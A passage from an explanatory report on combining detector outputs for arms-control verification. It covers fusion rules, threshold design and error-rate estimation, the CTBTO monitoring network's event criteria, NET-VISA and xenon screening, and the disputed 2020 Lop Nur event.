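| Precise layer alone | 0.1% | 2.0% | 70.0% |
| Weighted (two votes, one and one) | 1.6% | 3.5% | 84.4% |
| 2-of-3 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 78.8% |

The counting rule degrades least because no single layer can produce a finding. At the true rates, the precise layer no longer outweighs the other two combined, so 2-of-3 is one of the optimal rules.

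Errors in relaying reports do similar damage. If one in 100 reports from the precise layer is reversed by a clerical mistake or software fault, the likelihood ratio of an alarm from that layer falls from 700 to 63. Abdelkader and colleagues therefore calculate the weights from the error rates of the reports as the fusion centre receives them.

An overstated Pd mainly distorts how the inspectorate interprets a layer's silence. Suppose the inspectorate believes that the precise layer detects 99% of violations, when it actually detects 70%. It then gives that layer's alarm a likelihood ratio of 990 instead of 700, which makes little difference. But when the layer is silent, the inspectorate divides the odds of a violation by 100 instead of 3.3. If the other two layers alarm and the precise layer does not, the inspectorate calculates a likelihood ratio of 0.32 instead of 9.6, and so treats two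 alarms as evidence of compliance.

The harm from this mistake depends on how the regime sets its threshold. With a cost threshold of 5, the mistake makes the regime ignore the two alarms, and detection falls from 84% to 70%. With a false alarm limit of 2%, the mistake changes nothing, because the eight patterns stay in the same order and their false alarm probabilities do not depend on Pd. A false alarm limit therefore protects a regime from some exaggerated claims about detection, but not from those about false alarms.

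### Estimating the rates from past reports

False alarm probabilities are easier to measure than detection probabilities, as Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi (2013) note in *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability*, but confirming a low one still takes time. To be 95% confident that it is at most 0.1%, an inspectorate would need about 3,000 checks of complying sites without a false alarm, or 15 months of monthly checks at 200 sites. A shorter record can mislead, because a layer with a true rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of giving no false alarms in 1,000 checks. Entering zero for that layer's Pf would make its weight infinite, so any later alarm from it would override all the other layers.

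Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse this problem for experts with short records. They show that no decision rule is best for every set of competences. One of their rules weights each expert by the observed success rate minus one half, which keeps the weights finite but cannot fully use one outstanding expert. Another remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary false alarm and one imaginary correct silence to the record. After 1,000 checks without a false alarm, it estimates the false alarm rate at about 0.1%.

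Estimating Pd is harder because the inspectorate doesn't know which checks involved violations. Shapley and Grofman cite work suggesting that a voter's agreement with the majority can be used to estimate accuracy. This method would fail in a treaty with rare violations, since a broken layer that never alarmed would agree with the majority in more than 99% of checks.

*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes a better method, which compares each detector's decisions with the fused decisions of all the others and counts its apparent detections and false alarms. The method separates the fused decisions into reliable and unreliable ones. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* extends the method to cases where one hypothesis is more common than the other, and discards the unreliable decisions.

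The running example shows why discarding them matters. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a violation, and the inspectorate uses the other five layers to estimate one layer's detection probability. If it counts three alarms among the five as a violation, only 37% of the cases it labels as violations are real, and the estimate is 25% instead of 60%. If it requires four alarms, 92% are real and the estimate rises to 56%. But only about nine such cases would occur in 24,000 checks, so the estimate could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points.

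### Rules that do not need detection probabilities

Plain counting avoids the problem, since an inspectorate can choose k from the false alarm probabilities alone. A generalised likelihood ratio test also needs only the false alarm probabilities but still gives the layers different weights. It replaces each unknown quantity with the value that makes the observed reports most probable under violation. If Pd is known only to be at least Pf, that value is 1 for a layer that alarmed and Pf for one that stayed silent. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1/Pf, and silence has a ratio of 1.

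For the three layers above, the alarms have ratios of 1,000, 20 and 3.3. Multiplying them ranks the eight patterns in the same order as the true likelihood ratios, so under a 2% false alarm limit the test makes the same decisions as the Chair-Varshney rule. The two may not agree for other layers. If all layers have the same Pf, the test reduces to counting alarms, as Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi (2016) note in *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches*.

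The results of such a test are not likelihood ratios, so a government should not multiply its prior odds by them. They are always biased towards violation, because the test uses whichever values are most incriminating once the reports are in. For example, three silences give a ratio of 1, although the true ratio is 0.04.

A more informative version uses knowledge of what violations look like. In the 2016 paper, sensors search for a target of unknown position and power, and each possible position and power implies a detection probability for every sensor. The test uses the combination that best fits the reports. For a treaty, the alternatives could be methods of cheating. Suppose one method produces the detection probabilities in the three-layer example, while another completely evades the precise layer but doesn't affect the other two. If only the middling and noisy layers alarm, the likelihood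 ratio is 9.6 for the first method and 32 for the second. The generalised test uses 32. A Bayesian who thought both methods equally likely would use the average, about 21, which is a true likelihood ratio but depends on a judgement about how states cheat.

Estimating the detection probability (Pd) from the current reports can be worse than not estimating it. Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi (2013) compared plain counting with a rule that first estimates the sensors' common Pd from their reports, for identical sensors with unreliable links to the fusion centre. The estimate uses an approximation that gives more weight to reports from worse links. Counting did better in a theoretical comparison and in simulations with ten sensors, though the two rules perform equally well if all the links are equally reliable. The best of the practical rules used the known false alarm and transmission error rates without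 estimating Pd, but a layer with no track record has no known false alarm rate.

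## How does the nuclear test ban network combine its sensors?

The argument over the 1979 flash began with an alarm from a single satellite. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires more than one station to establish that an event occurred. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, so the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the network, called the International Monitoring System, on a provisional basis.

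The network uses four technologies. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound in the air too low-pitched for people to hear. These three "waveform" technologies can show when and where something released energy. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air, and some also collect xenon gas, which can show that the source was nuclear. The figures below, for the end of 2025, come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

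| Facility | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations | 73 | 80 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 307 | 337 |

The total was still 307 in February 2026, according to CTBTO (2026). A certified station has met the technical requirements but may not be working. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified even while the one at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, needed a cable repair. Engineers completed the repair in 2026, and CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

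The network's data are used to judge two questions: whether an event happened at some place and time, and whether it was a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO has a written fusion rule only for the first. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the second to the member states. The fusion rule therefore produces a bulletin of events, most of them earthquakes, and a false alarm at this stage is a listed event that never happened, not an accusation against a state.

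### From a signal to a list of events

Stations transmit their recordings to the International Data Centre, the CTBTO's processing centre, where they go through four stages:

1. Detection. Software compares the average strength of a station's signal over a short window with the average over a much longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. It then measures the arrival time, the strength, the direction of the source (azimuth) and the slowness. Slowness is the inverse of the wave's apparent speed along the ground, and it helps to show how far away the source was.
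2. Association. A program named Global Association divides the Earth's surface into cells and looks for detections at different stations that a single event in one cell could explain. Many of the candidate events overlap, so the program has to choose between them.
3. Automatic lists. One hour after the signals arrive, the centre issues a first list based on primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. It then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations for the events on that list. The second list, at four hours, adds those recordings and infrasound. The third, at six hours, adds late data.
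4. Review. Analysts work through the third list. They correct arrival times, delete events that the software built from unrelated signals, separate events that it merged, and search for events that it missed.

The early lists determine which auxiliary recordings the fusion centre requests. If an event is missing from those lists, the centre does not request the recordings that might have confirmed it. These requests make the network slightly different from the parallel arrangement, in which the centre sends nothing back to the sensors.

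The analysts make many changes to the third automatic list. From January 2018 to April 2021 it contained about 196,000 events, and the analysts saved about 160,000, including many that were not on the list. Every event they save goes into the Late Event Bulletin, but only those that also meet the event definition criteria go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the official product.

### The event definition criteria

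To meet the criteria, an event needs detections at three or more primary stations and a total weight above 4.5. Kitov (2026), in *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake*, lists the main weights. The arrival time of the first wave counts 1.0 at any station. Azimuth and slowness count 0.4 each at an array, which is a group of linked sensors, and 0.2 each at a station with one three-component sensor. Later waves from the same event count for less. Leaving those later waves aside, the weights add up as follows:

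| What the primary stations measured | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time, azimuth and slowness at two arrays | 3.6 | Fails |
| The same, with an arrival time at a third station | 4.6 | Passes |
| Time, azimuth and slowness at three single-sensor stations | 4.2 | Fails |
| Arrival times alone at four stations | 4.0 | Fails |
| Arrival times alone at five stations | 5.0 | Passes |

The criteria thus combine a weighted score with a k-of-n rule in which k is fixed at three. The score is cruder than the optimal Chair-Varshney weighting. It does not fall when stations miss an event, even if twenty nearby stations should have recorded it. The weights also depend on the type of station, not its error record, so an arrival at a noisy site counts as much as one at a quiet site of the same type.

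The criteria now exclude a large share of the events analysts consider real. In a 2025 conference poster, *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products*, Nikolova and Spiliopoulos reconstructed the criteria and applied them to ten years of data. Their version admitted only 13 events too many out of about 363,000. They found that about 26.5% of analyst-reviewed events failed the criteria in the previous five years, compared with 4.5% in 2002. Between 2002 and 2024, the number of events analysts saved each year nearly doubled, from 24,114 to 47,553, while the number in the official bulletin grew by only about half, from 23,082 to 34,849.

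With k fixed, a larger network makes any given event more likely to reach three stations, which helps to explain why the official bulletin grew at all. But more stations and better software also reveal many weaker events that only two primary stations record. Of the excluded events with a weight of at least 3.5, 70% had weights between 3.6 and 3.7, the range that two complete arrays produce. It is especially hard for infrasound and hydroacoustic events to reach three stations, because winds and ocean conditions often block the sound.

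Nikolova and Spiliopoulos propose that two primary stations and a weight above 3.5 should be enough if the location is good. The location's uncertainty ellipse would have to cover less than 10,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 56 km, and could not be too elongated. They estimate that this rule would add 10% to 17% to the official bulletin.

Reducing k from three to two would be dangerous if automatic events went straight into the bulletin. If each of 45 primary stations had a 1% chance of recording an unrelated signal that happened to fit a supposed event, three or more stations would do so in 1.0% of cases, and two or more in 7.5%. The proposal is safer than that because analysts have already examined every event to which the criteria apply. But Nikolova and Spiliopoulos do not check the extra events against an independent catalogue, so the false alarm rate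 under their criteria is unknown.

Pearce (2013), then at the CTBTO, had made a more basic criticism in *Role of 'Event Definition Criteria' in Compromising the Improvement of CTBTO Seismic Data Processing*. The criteria date from a prototype data centre in the mid-1990s and were meant mainly to limit the analysts' workload. They don't account for location uncertainty or any other measure of an event's quality. Pearce argued that the CTBTO's data centre should use quality measures instead, and apply them only as a final filter. When engineers also use the criteria to build events or grade new software, they penalise software for finding real events that the criteria exclude. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) later reported an example of this in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, where applying the criteria to the output of a newer association program lowered its performance by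 5%.

Analyst workload is still a constraint. Kitov recalls that after the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, the automatic system produced so many signals and candidate events that analysts could not review them by the normal procedure. There has to be some limit on what analysts review, even if it is a poor test of what happened.

### A Bayesian program for finding events

That newer program is NET-VISA, which grew out of a 2009 workshop between the CTBTO and machine-learning researchers. Global Association depends on many parameters that specialists find slow and difficult to tune. NET-VISA instead uses a probability model and estimates most of its values from the analysts' past bulletins. The model covers how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, how much arrival times differ from predictions, and how often each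 station registers false detections.

The program proposes candidate events from the detections, reassigns detections between them, shifts their locations to improve the fit, and deletes those that score too low. An event's score compares two explanations of the same data. In one, the event happened and caused its detections. In the other, there was no event and the detections are noise or the tail of some earlier wave. In simplified form,

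score = prior odds of an event there × product over stations of (probability of the station's report if the event happened ÷ probability if it did not).

The terms after the prior odds form a likelihood ratio, built up station by station as in the Chair-Varshney rule. A station's failure to detect a signal therefore counts as evidence against an event, which it does not under the event definition criteria.

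The program learns where to expect events partly from past earthquakes, so its prior could make it harder to detect a test in a place without them. The developers therefore gave every location some chance of an event. They also checked North Korea's 2013 test, which scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale. Its location contributed −12.7, and the location term for all events that year ranged only from −4.4 to −23.8. The prior hardly matters for such a strong signal. A small explosion that only three stations detect would score far lower, so an unlikely location would remove a larger share of its score.

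#### The operational test

Both programs processed the same detections from July 2018 to July 2019, and the developers compared the results with the official bulletin:

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed events that the program recovered | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Automatic events with no match in the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed 13.6% of the reviewed events and the older program missed 30.2%. The comparison somewhat favours NET-VISA, because by then analysts were adding events from NET-VISA's list to the bulletin after they had finished with the older program's list. Any event added this way counted as a success for NET-VISA and usually as a miss for the older program. NET-VISA also did better on both measures in an earlier test on data from 2013, which did not have this problem.

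An unmatched event may still be real, because the official bulletin leaves out real events that fail its criteria and analysts overlook others. In one small trial, two analysts examined 116 NET-VISA events from three days of data that they had already reviewed. They accepted 42 (36%) as real, but only six met the criteria for the official bulletin. The other 36 would have counted as unmatched in the table.

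When the developers chose how much past data to train the program on, they counted a false event as one-tenth as bad as a missed one. At that ratio, an event is worth showing to an analyst if it has more than a 1-in-11 chance of being real, and the events in the small trial were well above that threshold. A false event at this stage wastes some of an analyst's time. The same ratio would be reckless for an accusation, so a regime with several stages can weigh false and missed events differently at each.

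#### Where the program stands now

All analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 as a supplement to the older program. In the following 1,200 days the number of events they saved rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day. In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group approved NET-VISA to replace Global Association as the starting point for the analysts' review.

The approved version of NET-VISA uses "long-term priors". The system used to re-estimate its values every week from recent data, and some experts worried that a faulty update might disrupt operations. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, trained it on about ten years of data instead. In a test on about two months of events, it recovered 78% of analyst-reviewed events, up from 77%. They kept the earlier weighting, in which a missed event counts roughly ten times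 as much as a false one.

The change may widen the gap between the events analysts find and those in the official bulletin. NET-VISA uses auxiliary stations more, and these do not count towards the three primary stations that the criteria require. In the eastern Mediterranean, it formed 3,188 events, compared with 1,478 for the older program over the same period. It linked an auxiliary station on Crete to its events 5,050 times, compared with 331 for the older program. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos expect the share of excluded events to rise above 26.5% with further reliance on NET-VISA, unless the CTBTO revises the criteria.

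### Adding xenon to the evidence

Seismic waves can suggest an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear. To show that, the network relies on radioactive particles and four forms of xenon that a nuclear explosion creates. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* explains that xenon is useful because it is more likely than particles to escape from an underground explosion, and it neither reacts chemically nor settles out of the air. Of the 40 xenon systems planned for the network, 32 were installed and 26 were certified at the end of 2025.

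Xenon may reach a station thousands of kilometres from an explosion, days or weeks later, so analysts need an atmospheric transport model to connect it with a seismic event. The model uses wind data to calculate where a release would have travelled. Analysts can run it forwards from a suspicious event to predict which stations should detect xenon and when. They can also run it backwards from a xenon sample to find the places and times the gas could have come from, then search those for a waveform event.

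Samples without xenon help too, because they rule out some sources. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* used 57 measurements from four stations, taken in April 2013, about two months after North Korea's test. Together, the detections and non-detections narrowed the region the xenon could have come from.

A match in place and time can easily be a coincidence. The official bulletin listed about 95 events a day in 2024. A model might trace xenon to a ten-day window and an area covering 1% of the Earth's surface. If events were spread evenly over the globe, about nine would fall inside by chance. The match would mean more in a region with few earthquakes, or if the waves looked like those from an explosion.

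The ratios between xenon isotopes provide a further check. The four isotopes have half-lives from nine hours to twelve days, so their ratios change predictably after an explosion. *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening*, by Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, treats this check as a hypothesis test with a threshold on the ratios. Analysts can use the time of a seismic event as the starting point to calculate what the ratios should be when the air reaches the station. But this requires at least two isotopes in the same sample, and the shortest-lived one almost disappears within a week.

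#### Xenon from hospitals and reactors

Most false alarms from xenon come from civilian nuclear work. The largest source is medical isotope production, according to *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon background* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018). Research reactors and nuclear power plants also contribute.

A xenon detection can therefore be much stronger evidence of a nuclear test at one station than at another. At Schauinsland in Germany, between 40% and 66% of samples contain civilian xenon. Even if a test were certain to produce a detection there, the likelihood ratio would be at most 2.5 if the rate were 40%, and 1.5 if it were 66%. The station in Tahiti detects almost no civilian xenon. If civilian xenon appeared in 1% of samples at such a station, a detection could have a likelihood ratio of up to 100.

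For this reason the data centre compares each measurement with the station's own history and flags unusually high values. This reduces false alarms at busy stations but raises the chance of missing a small test, whose xenon could fall within the normal range. The comparison also fails when the civilian background changes. *Investigating unusual high-level radioxenon detection episodes at several locations of the IMS* (Bare, 2025) describes long periods of raised xenon at several stations. *Tuning alarm levels for Xenon isotope detection* (Kimstrand, 2025) examines how to set the alarm levels.

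In a newer approach, analysts check whether ordinary emissions from known facilities, carried by that week's winds, could explain a detection. They can then flag a suspicious sample even when its concentration is normal, or dismiss a high concentration that the emissions explain. This requires data on what the facilities released, which analysts often lack. To learn more about the xenon background, the CTBTO has been operating three transportable measurement systems in Japan.

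### The dispute over 22 June 2020

A US accusation in February 2026 tested what the network could establish about a very small event. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its test ban obligations. DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

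China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, released some of the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 seismic event from about 450 miles away. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

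The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, was far more cautious. He said that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Both events were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest explosion the network can currently identify. On 6 February, Floyd had said that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the events, and Osugi finds it unclear why his later statement differed. The two statements are compatible, since an event can be too small to show the characteristics of an explosion.

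#### What independent analysts found

The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a signal at the right time. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they often are after an explosion. But NORSAR warned that small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

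The event definition criteria require three stations, so a recording from one good station does not meet them. An accusation based on that recording alone would amount to using an OR rule. The pattern of the waves makes an explosion more likely, but how much more depends on how often small earthquakes in the area produce similar patterns. A government's conclusion also depends on its prior, which secret intelligence could have raised. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence about the event.

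The location is also uncertain. The coordinates in Floyd's statement put the two events about 59 km apart, and according to Osugi, both were more than 100 km from the Lop Nur test site, where Yeaw placed the explosion. NORSAR said the data could not determine the location precisely. The location matters because seismologists can detect much smaller explosions at a known test site, perhaps down to a few tonnes, by comparing new signals with recordings of old tests there. The method works less well for explosions elsewhere.

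Decoupling makes the size of any explosion hard to judge. NORSAR's analysis implied 3 to 15 tonnes if the explosion was not decoupled, according to Osugi. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report which found that decoupling had reduced an explosion's apparent size by a factor of up to 70 in salt, and would reduce it by a factor of about 20 to 40 in hard rock. With decoupling, the true yield could have been 60 to 600 tonnes in rock, or up to about 1,000 in salt. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, according to Liang, but Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the area's salt makes it suitable for decoupling.

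The decoupling claim explains why a nuclear test might have left such a weak signal, but a small earthquake would leave a weak signal too, so the claim is not evidence that a test took place. Better data on decoupled explosions could help distinguish a decoupled test from an earthquake. In autumn 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

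Other sources added little evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the event, and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace, so the images are weak evidence against one. Nobody has announced a detection of xenon or radioactive particles from the event. This is also weak evidence against a test, because a small explosion deep underground might release no gas that a distant station could detect.

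#### No power to inspect

In a case like this, the treaty allows a state to ask another for clarification, directly or through the CTBTO, and to request an on-site inspection, in which an international team would search the area for evidence of a nuclear explosion. Neither option is available until the treaty enters into force. Inspectors would also have needed to arrive soon after the event, when short-lived isotopes could still have been present, but the United States made its accusation more than five years later.

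Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a voluntary substitute for treaty inspections, in which China, Russia and the United States would allow visits to one another's test sites. The CTBTO continues to prepare for inspections and chose Namibia to host its first full field exercise since 2014. But it cannot inspect Lop Nur or any other site until the nine missing states, including China and the United States, ratify the treaty.

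## How sensitive should each layer be?

The comparison of OR, AND and k-of-n rules so far kept every layer at a 5% false alarm probability. A regime can also set each layer's sensitivity, and the best threshold for one layer depends on the fusion rule and the other layers' thresholds.

Like the added seventh layer, any layer under a k-of-n rule affects the finding only when exactly k − 1 of the others have alarmed. Whoever sets the layer's threshold should therefore assume that this has happened. If R is the likelihood ratio of that pattern of reports from the other layers, the layer should alarm when its own likelihood ratio times R exceeds the cost threshold η. This gives

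layer's threshold (as a likelihood ratio) = η ÷ R.

In the running example, R is about 1/76 under OR, because the other five layers must all be silent. A reading must be strong enough to outweigh those five silences before the layer should alarm. Under 3-of-6, two of the other layers have alarmed and three have not, so R is about 11 and a much weaker reading is enough. Under AND, the other five have all alarmed and R is about 249,000, so the layer should alarm at almost anything. R also depends on the other layers' thresholds, because a stricter layer's alarm is stronger evidence and its silence is weaker evidence.

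### Comparing the rules at the same false alarm rate

Suppose each layer's score follows the same two bell curves as the power meter's, centred on 0 for a complying party and 1.9 for a cheating one. All six layers share one threshold, chosen so that the aggregate false alarm probability is 5% per check. Under the 3-of-6 rule, the binomial tail equals 5% when each layer has a false alarm probability of 15.3%, which puts the threshold at 1.02. At that threshold, each layer detects 81% of violations and the regime detects 98.6%.

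The table repeats this calculation for every rule. The last two columns use a stricter limit of 1 in 24,000, which would mean about one false alarm in ten years of monthly checks at 200 sites.

| Rule | Threshold for a 5% limit | Each layer's false alarm probability | Regime's detection probability | Threshold for a 1-in-24,000 limit | Regime's detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2.39 | 0.85% | 89.5% | 4.35 | 4% |
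| 2-of-6 | 1.53 | 6.3% | 97.6% | 2.93 | 22% |
| 3-of-6 | 1.02 | 15% | 98.6% | 2.23 | 40% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.61 | 27% | 98.5% | 1.73 | 47% |
| 5-of-6 | 0.21 | 42% | 97.3% | 1.31 | 47% |
| AND | −0.27 | 61% | 91.4% | 0.89 | 36% |

With every layer's threshold fixed at 1.64, OR detected 99.6% of violations and AND only 4.7%, but OR also produced far more false alarms. To meet the 5% false alarm limit, OR needs much higher thresholds, which reduce each layer's detection probability from 60% to 31%, while AND can use very low ones. Most of the apparent difference between the two rules came from giving both the same threshold, which suited neither.

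The middle rules are still better, because they make more use of moderately suspicious readings. Under the re-tuned OR rule, readings of 2.2 on two layers don't raise an alarm, although together they are about 116 times as likely under violation as under compliance. Under AND, one low reading prevents an alarm even when the other five are high. A stricter false alarm limit favours larger values of k. At a limit of 1 in 24,000, OR is nearly useless, and AND detects about nine times as many violations as OR does.

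A layer that is well tuned for the system can look like a bad detector on its own. Under the AND rule, each layer alarms in 61% of checks on a complying party. In the survey chapter *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis warns against reading the sensors' messages as tentative verdicts, because the best messages for the system may be very poor as individual decisions.

### Two detectors and two coupled equations

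Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended classical detection theory to two detectors that make separate decisions without communicating but whose errors are penalised jointly. Sandell's (1984) summary of the result, in *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory*, is that each detector should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold, and that two coupled nonlinear equations determine the two thresholds. The result requires the detectors' observations to be conditionally independent.

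One of their cost functions shows where the coupling comes from. The cost is 0 if both detectors are right, 1 if one is wrong, and c if both are wrong, with c greater than 2. Write f₂ for the second detector's false alarm probability and m₂ for its probability of a miss. If the party complies, a false alarm by the first detector adds 1 to the cost when the second is right and c − 1 when the second is wrong, so on average it adds 1 + (c − 2)f₂. The same reasoning applies to a miss. The first detector's threshold is therefore

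η₁ = (probability of compliance ÷ probability of violation) × [1 + (c − 2)f₂] ÷ [1 + (c − 2)m₂].

The equation for η₂ is the same, with f₁ and m₁ in place of f₂ and m₂. Since each detector's f and m depend on its own threshold, the two equations have to be solved together. If c were 2, the cost of two errors would be the sum of their separate costs, the brackets would equal 1, and each threshold could be set independently.

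### When no single change helps

A set of decision rules is person-by-person optimal if no detector can lower the total cost by changing only its own rule. Every optimal design has this property, but a design can have it without being optimal. Solving the coupled equations finds designs with this property. Viswanathan and Varshney note that with two detectors, the equations may have several locally optimal solutions, and the designer must examine each one.

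For example, suppose that in the cost function above, c is 100, compliance and violation are equally likely, and both detectors have the bell curves used earlier. Setting both thresholds to 0.95 satisfies the equations and gives an expected cost of 3.21. Raising or lowering just one threshold by 0.5 increases the cost to 3.72, but raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 reduces it to 2.75. Moving them further apart, to about 3.3 and −1.4, reduces it to 0.96. One detector then almost never alarms and the other almost always does, so at least one of them is nearly always right.

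Tsitsiklis thought that a person-by-person optimal design might not even be a local optimum. The pair at 0.95 is an example, because small changes to both thresholds together can improve it even though changing only one cannot.

A fixed limit on false alarms makes the problem worse. Suppose a six-layer regime uses OR with a 5% limit, but five layers have thresholds so high that they never alarm, and the sixth has a threshold of 1.64. The regime detects 60% of violations. Lowering any threshold would exceed the limit, and raising only the sixth layer's threshold would lose detections. OR could detect 89.5% within the same limit, but only if the sixth layer's threshold rises while the others fall.

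### Identical sensors with different thresholds

The six layers in the table share a threshold because they are identical, but a shared threshold is not always optimal, even for identical layers. The example with c = 100 is one exception, but it depends on an unusual cost function, so Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, gives another that uses the ordinary probability of error. Two identical, conditionally independent sensors each return a reading of 1, 2 or 3. In treaty terms, a complying party produces these readings with probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0%, and a cheating party produces each with probability one third. Compliance and violation are equally likely.

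Each sensor can be set to alarm at 2 or 3 (lenient) or only at 3 (strict). OR is the best fusion rule in every case.

| Sensor settings | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Both lenient | 23.6% |
| Both strict | 22.2% |
| One lenient, one strict | 21.1% |

Using different settings for each layer helps only a little here. Tsitsiklis reports that, in numerical experiments, requiring identical rules often reduced performance little or not at all. Identical rules also make the design much simpler, since there is only one threshold to find.

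Tsitsiklis proved that, with two hypotheses and yes-or-no reports, identical thresholds become optimal as the number of identical sensors grows, meaning that errors vanish at the fastest possible rate. This holds both for the total probability of error and for misses under a fixed false alarm limit. For the bell curves above, the limiting threshold is 0.95 in the first case and about 0.4 in the second. With only six layers, however, the best thresholds in the table still depend strongly on k.

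### When the design problem becomes intractable

These results depend heavily on conditional independence. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, studied what happens without it. In their problem, two sensors each receive one observation from a finite list. The designer knows the probability of every pair of observations, and each pair is possible under only one of the two hypotheses, so anyone who saw both observations would know which hypothesis was true. Each sensor sends one bit, and the fusion centre combines the two bits with AND. They asked whether any reporting rules for the two sensors keep the probability of error at or below a given number.

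They proved that this question is NP-complete. No known method answers all such questions in time that grows only as a power of the lists' length, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding the best pair of rules is at least as hard (NP-hard). Replacing AND with another fusion rule, or letting the designer choose the rule, does not remove the difficulty.

Dependence between the observations makes the problem hard. Under conditional independence, the best rules are likelihood-ratio thresholds, so a sensor with 20 possible readings has only 21 candidate rules, and two such sensors have 441 pairs of rules. Without independence, any set of readings might be the best one to alarm on, so each sensor has 2²⁰ candidate rules and there are about a trillion pairs.

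An example from Tsitsiklis shows why thresholds can fail. Two sensors always get the same reading, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and higher readings are more suspicious. If one sensor alarms at 3 and 4, and the other alarms at 2 and 4, the centre can work out the exact reading from their two reports. The second sensor's rule is not a threshold, because it alarms at 2 but not at the more suspicious 3. If both sensors use thresholds, the centre cannot tell all four readings apart.

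The hardness result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and small problems can still be solved by brute force. Six conditionally independent layers with 20 possible readings each have 21⁶, or about 86 million, combinations of thresholds. A computer can manageably find the best fusion rule for each combination by ranking 64 patterns of reports. For a treaty regime of this size, finding out how readings from cheating parties are distributed would be harder than finding the thresholds. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers, however, so exhaustive search is impractical for large sensor networks.

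### Practical methods

The usual method is to start with some set of thresholds, find the best rule for the first sensor with the others fixed, do the same for each remaining sensor in turn, and repeat the cycle. No step can make the design worse, and Tsitsiklis describes the method as quite successful in practice. But it cannot improve on a person-by-person optimal design, such as the pair of thresholds at 0.95, so it makes sense to try several starting points. Another version recalculates the fusion rule after adjusting each sensor, because the fusion rule matters much more than any one sensor's threshold.

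The stuck OR regime shows why this method cannot be applied directly when there is a fixed false alarm limit. One workaround is to minimise a weighted sum of the missed detection and false alarm probabilities, adjusting the weight until the design meets the limit. Tsitsiklis points out that this can miss the best design, because the curve of achievable detection and false alarm probabilities may have dents, and no weight will select a design in a dent. Switching at random between two complete designs, with all sensors following the same coin toss, can do at least as well as any design in a dent.

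If all the sensors are identical, the designer can search over one shared threshold and one value of k, but the search can stop at a local minimum that isn't the best solution. For 20 detectors looking for a radio signal, Duan, Yang and Scharf, in *Optimal Local Detection for Sensor Fusion by Large Deviation Analysis*, found four local minima, and the number increased as they added detectors. They instead calculated the threshold that would be best for a very large network, which requires only a one-dimensional search and no prior probability of a signal. In their simulations, this threshold performed almost as well as exhaustive search even with few detectors, and better than one chosen to minimise each detector's own error.

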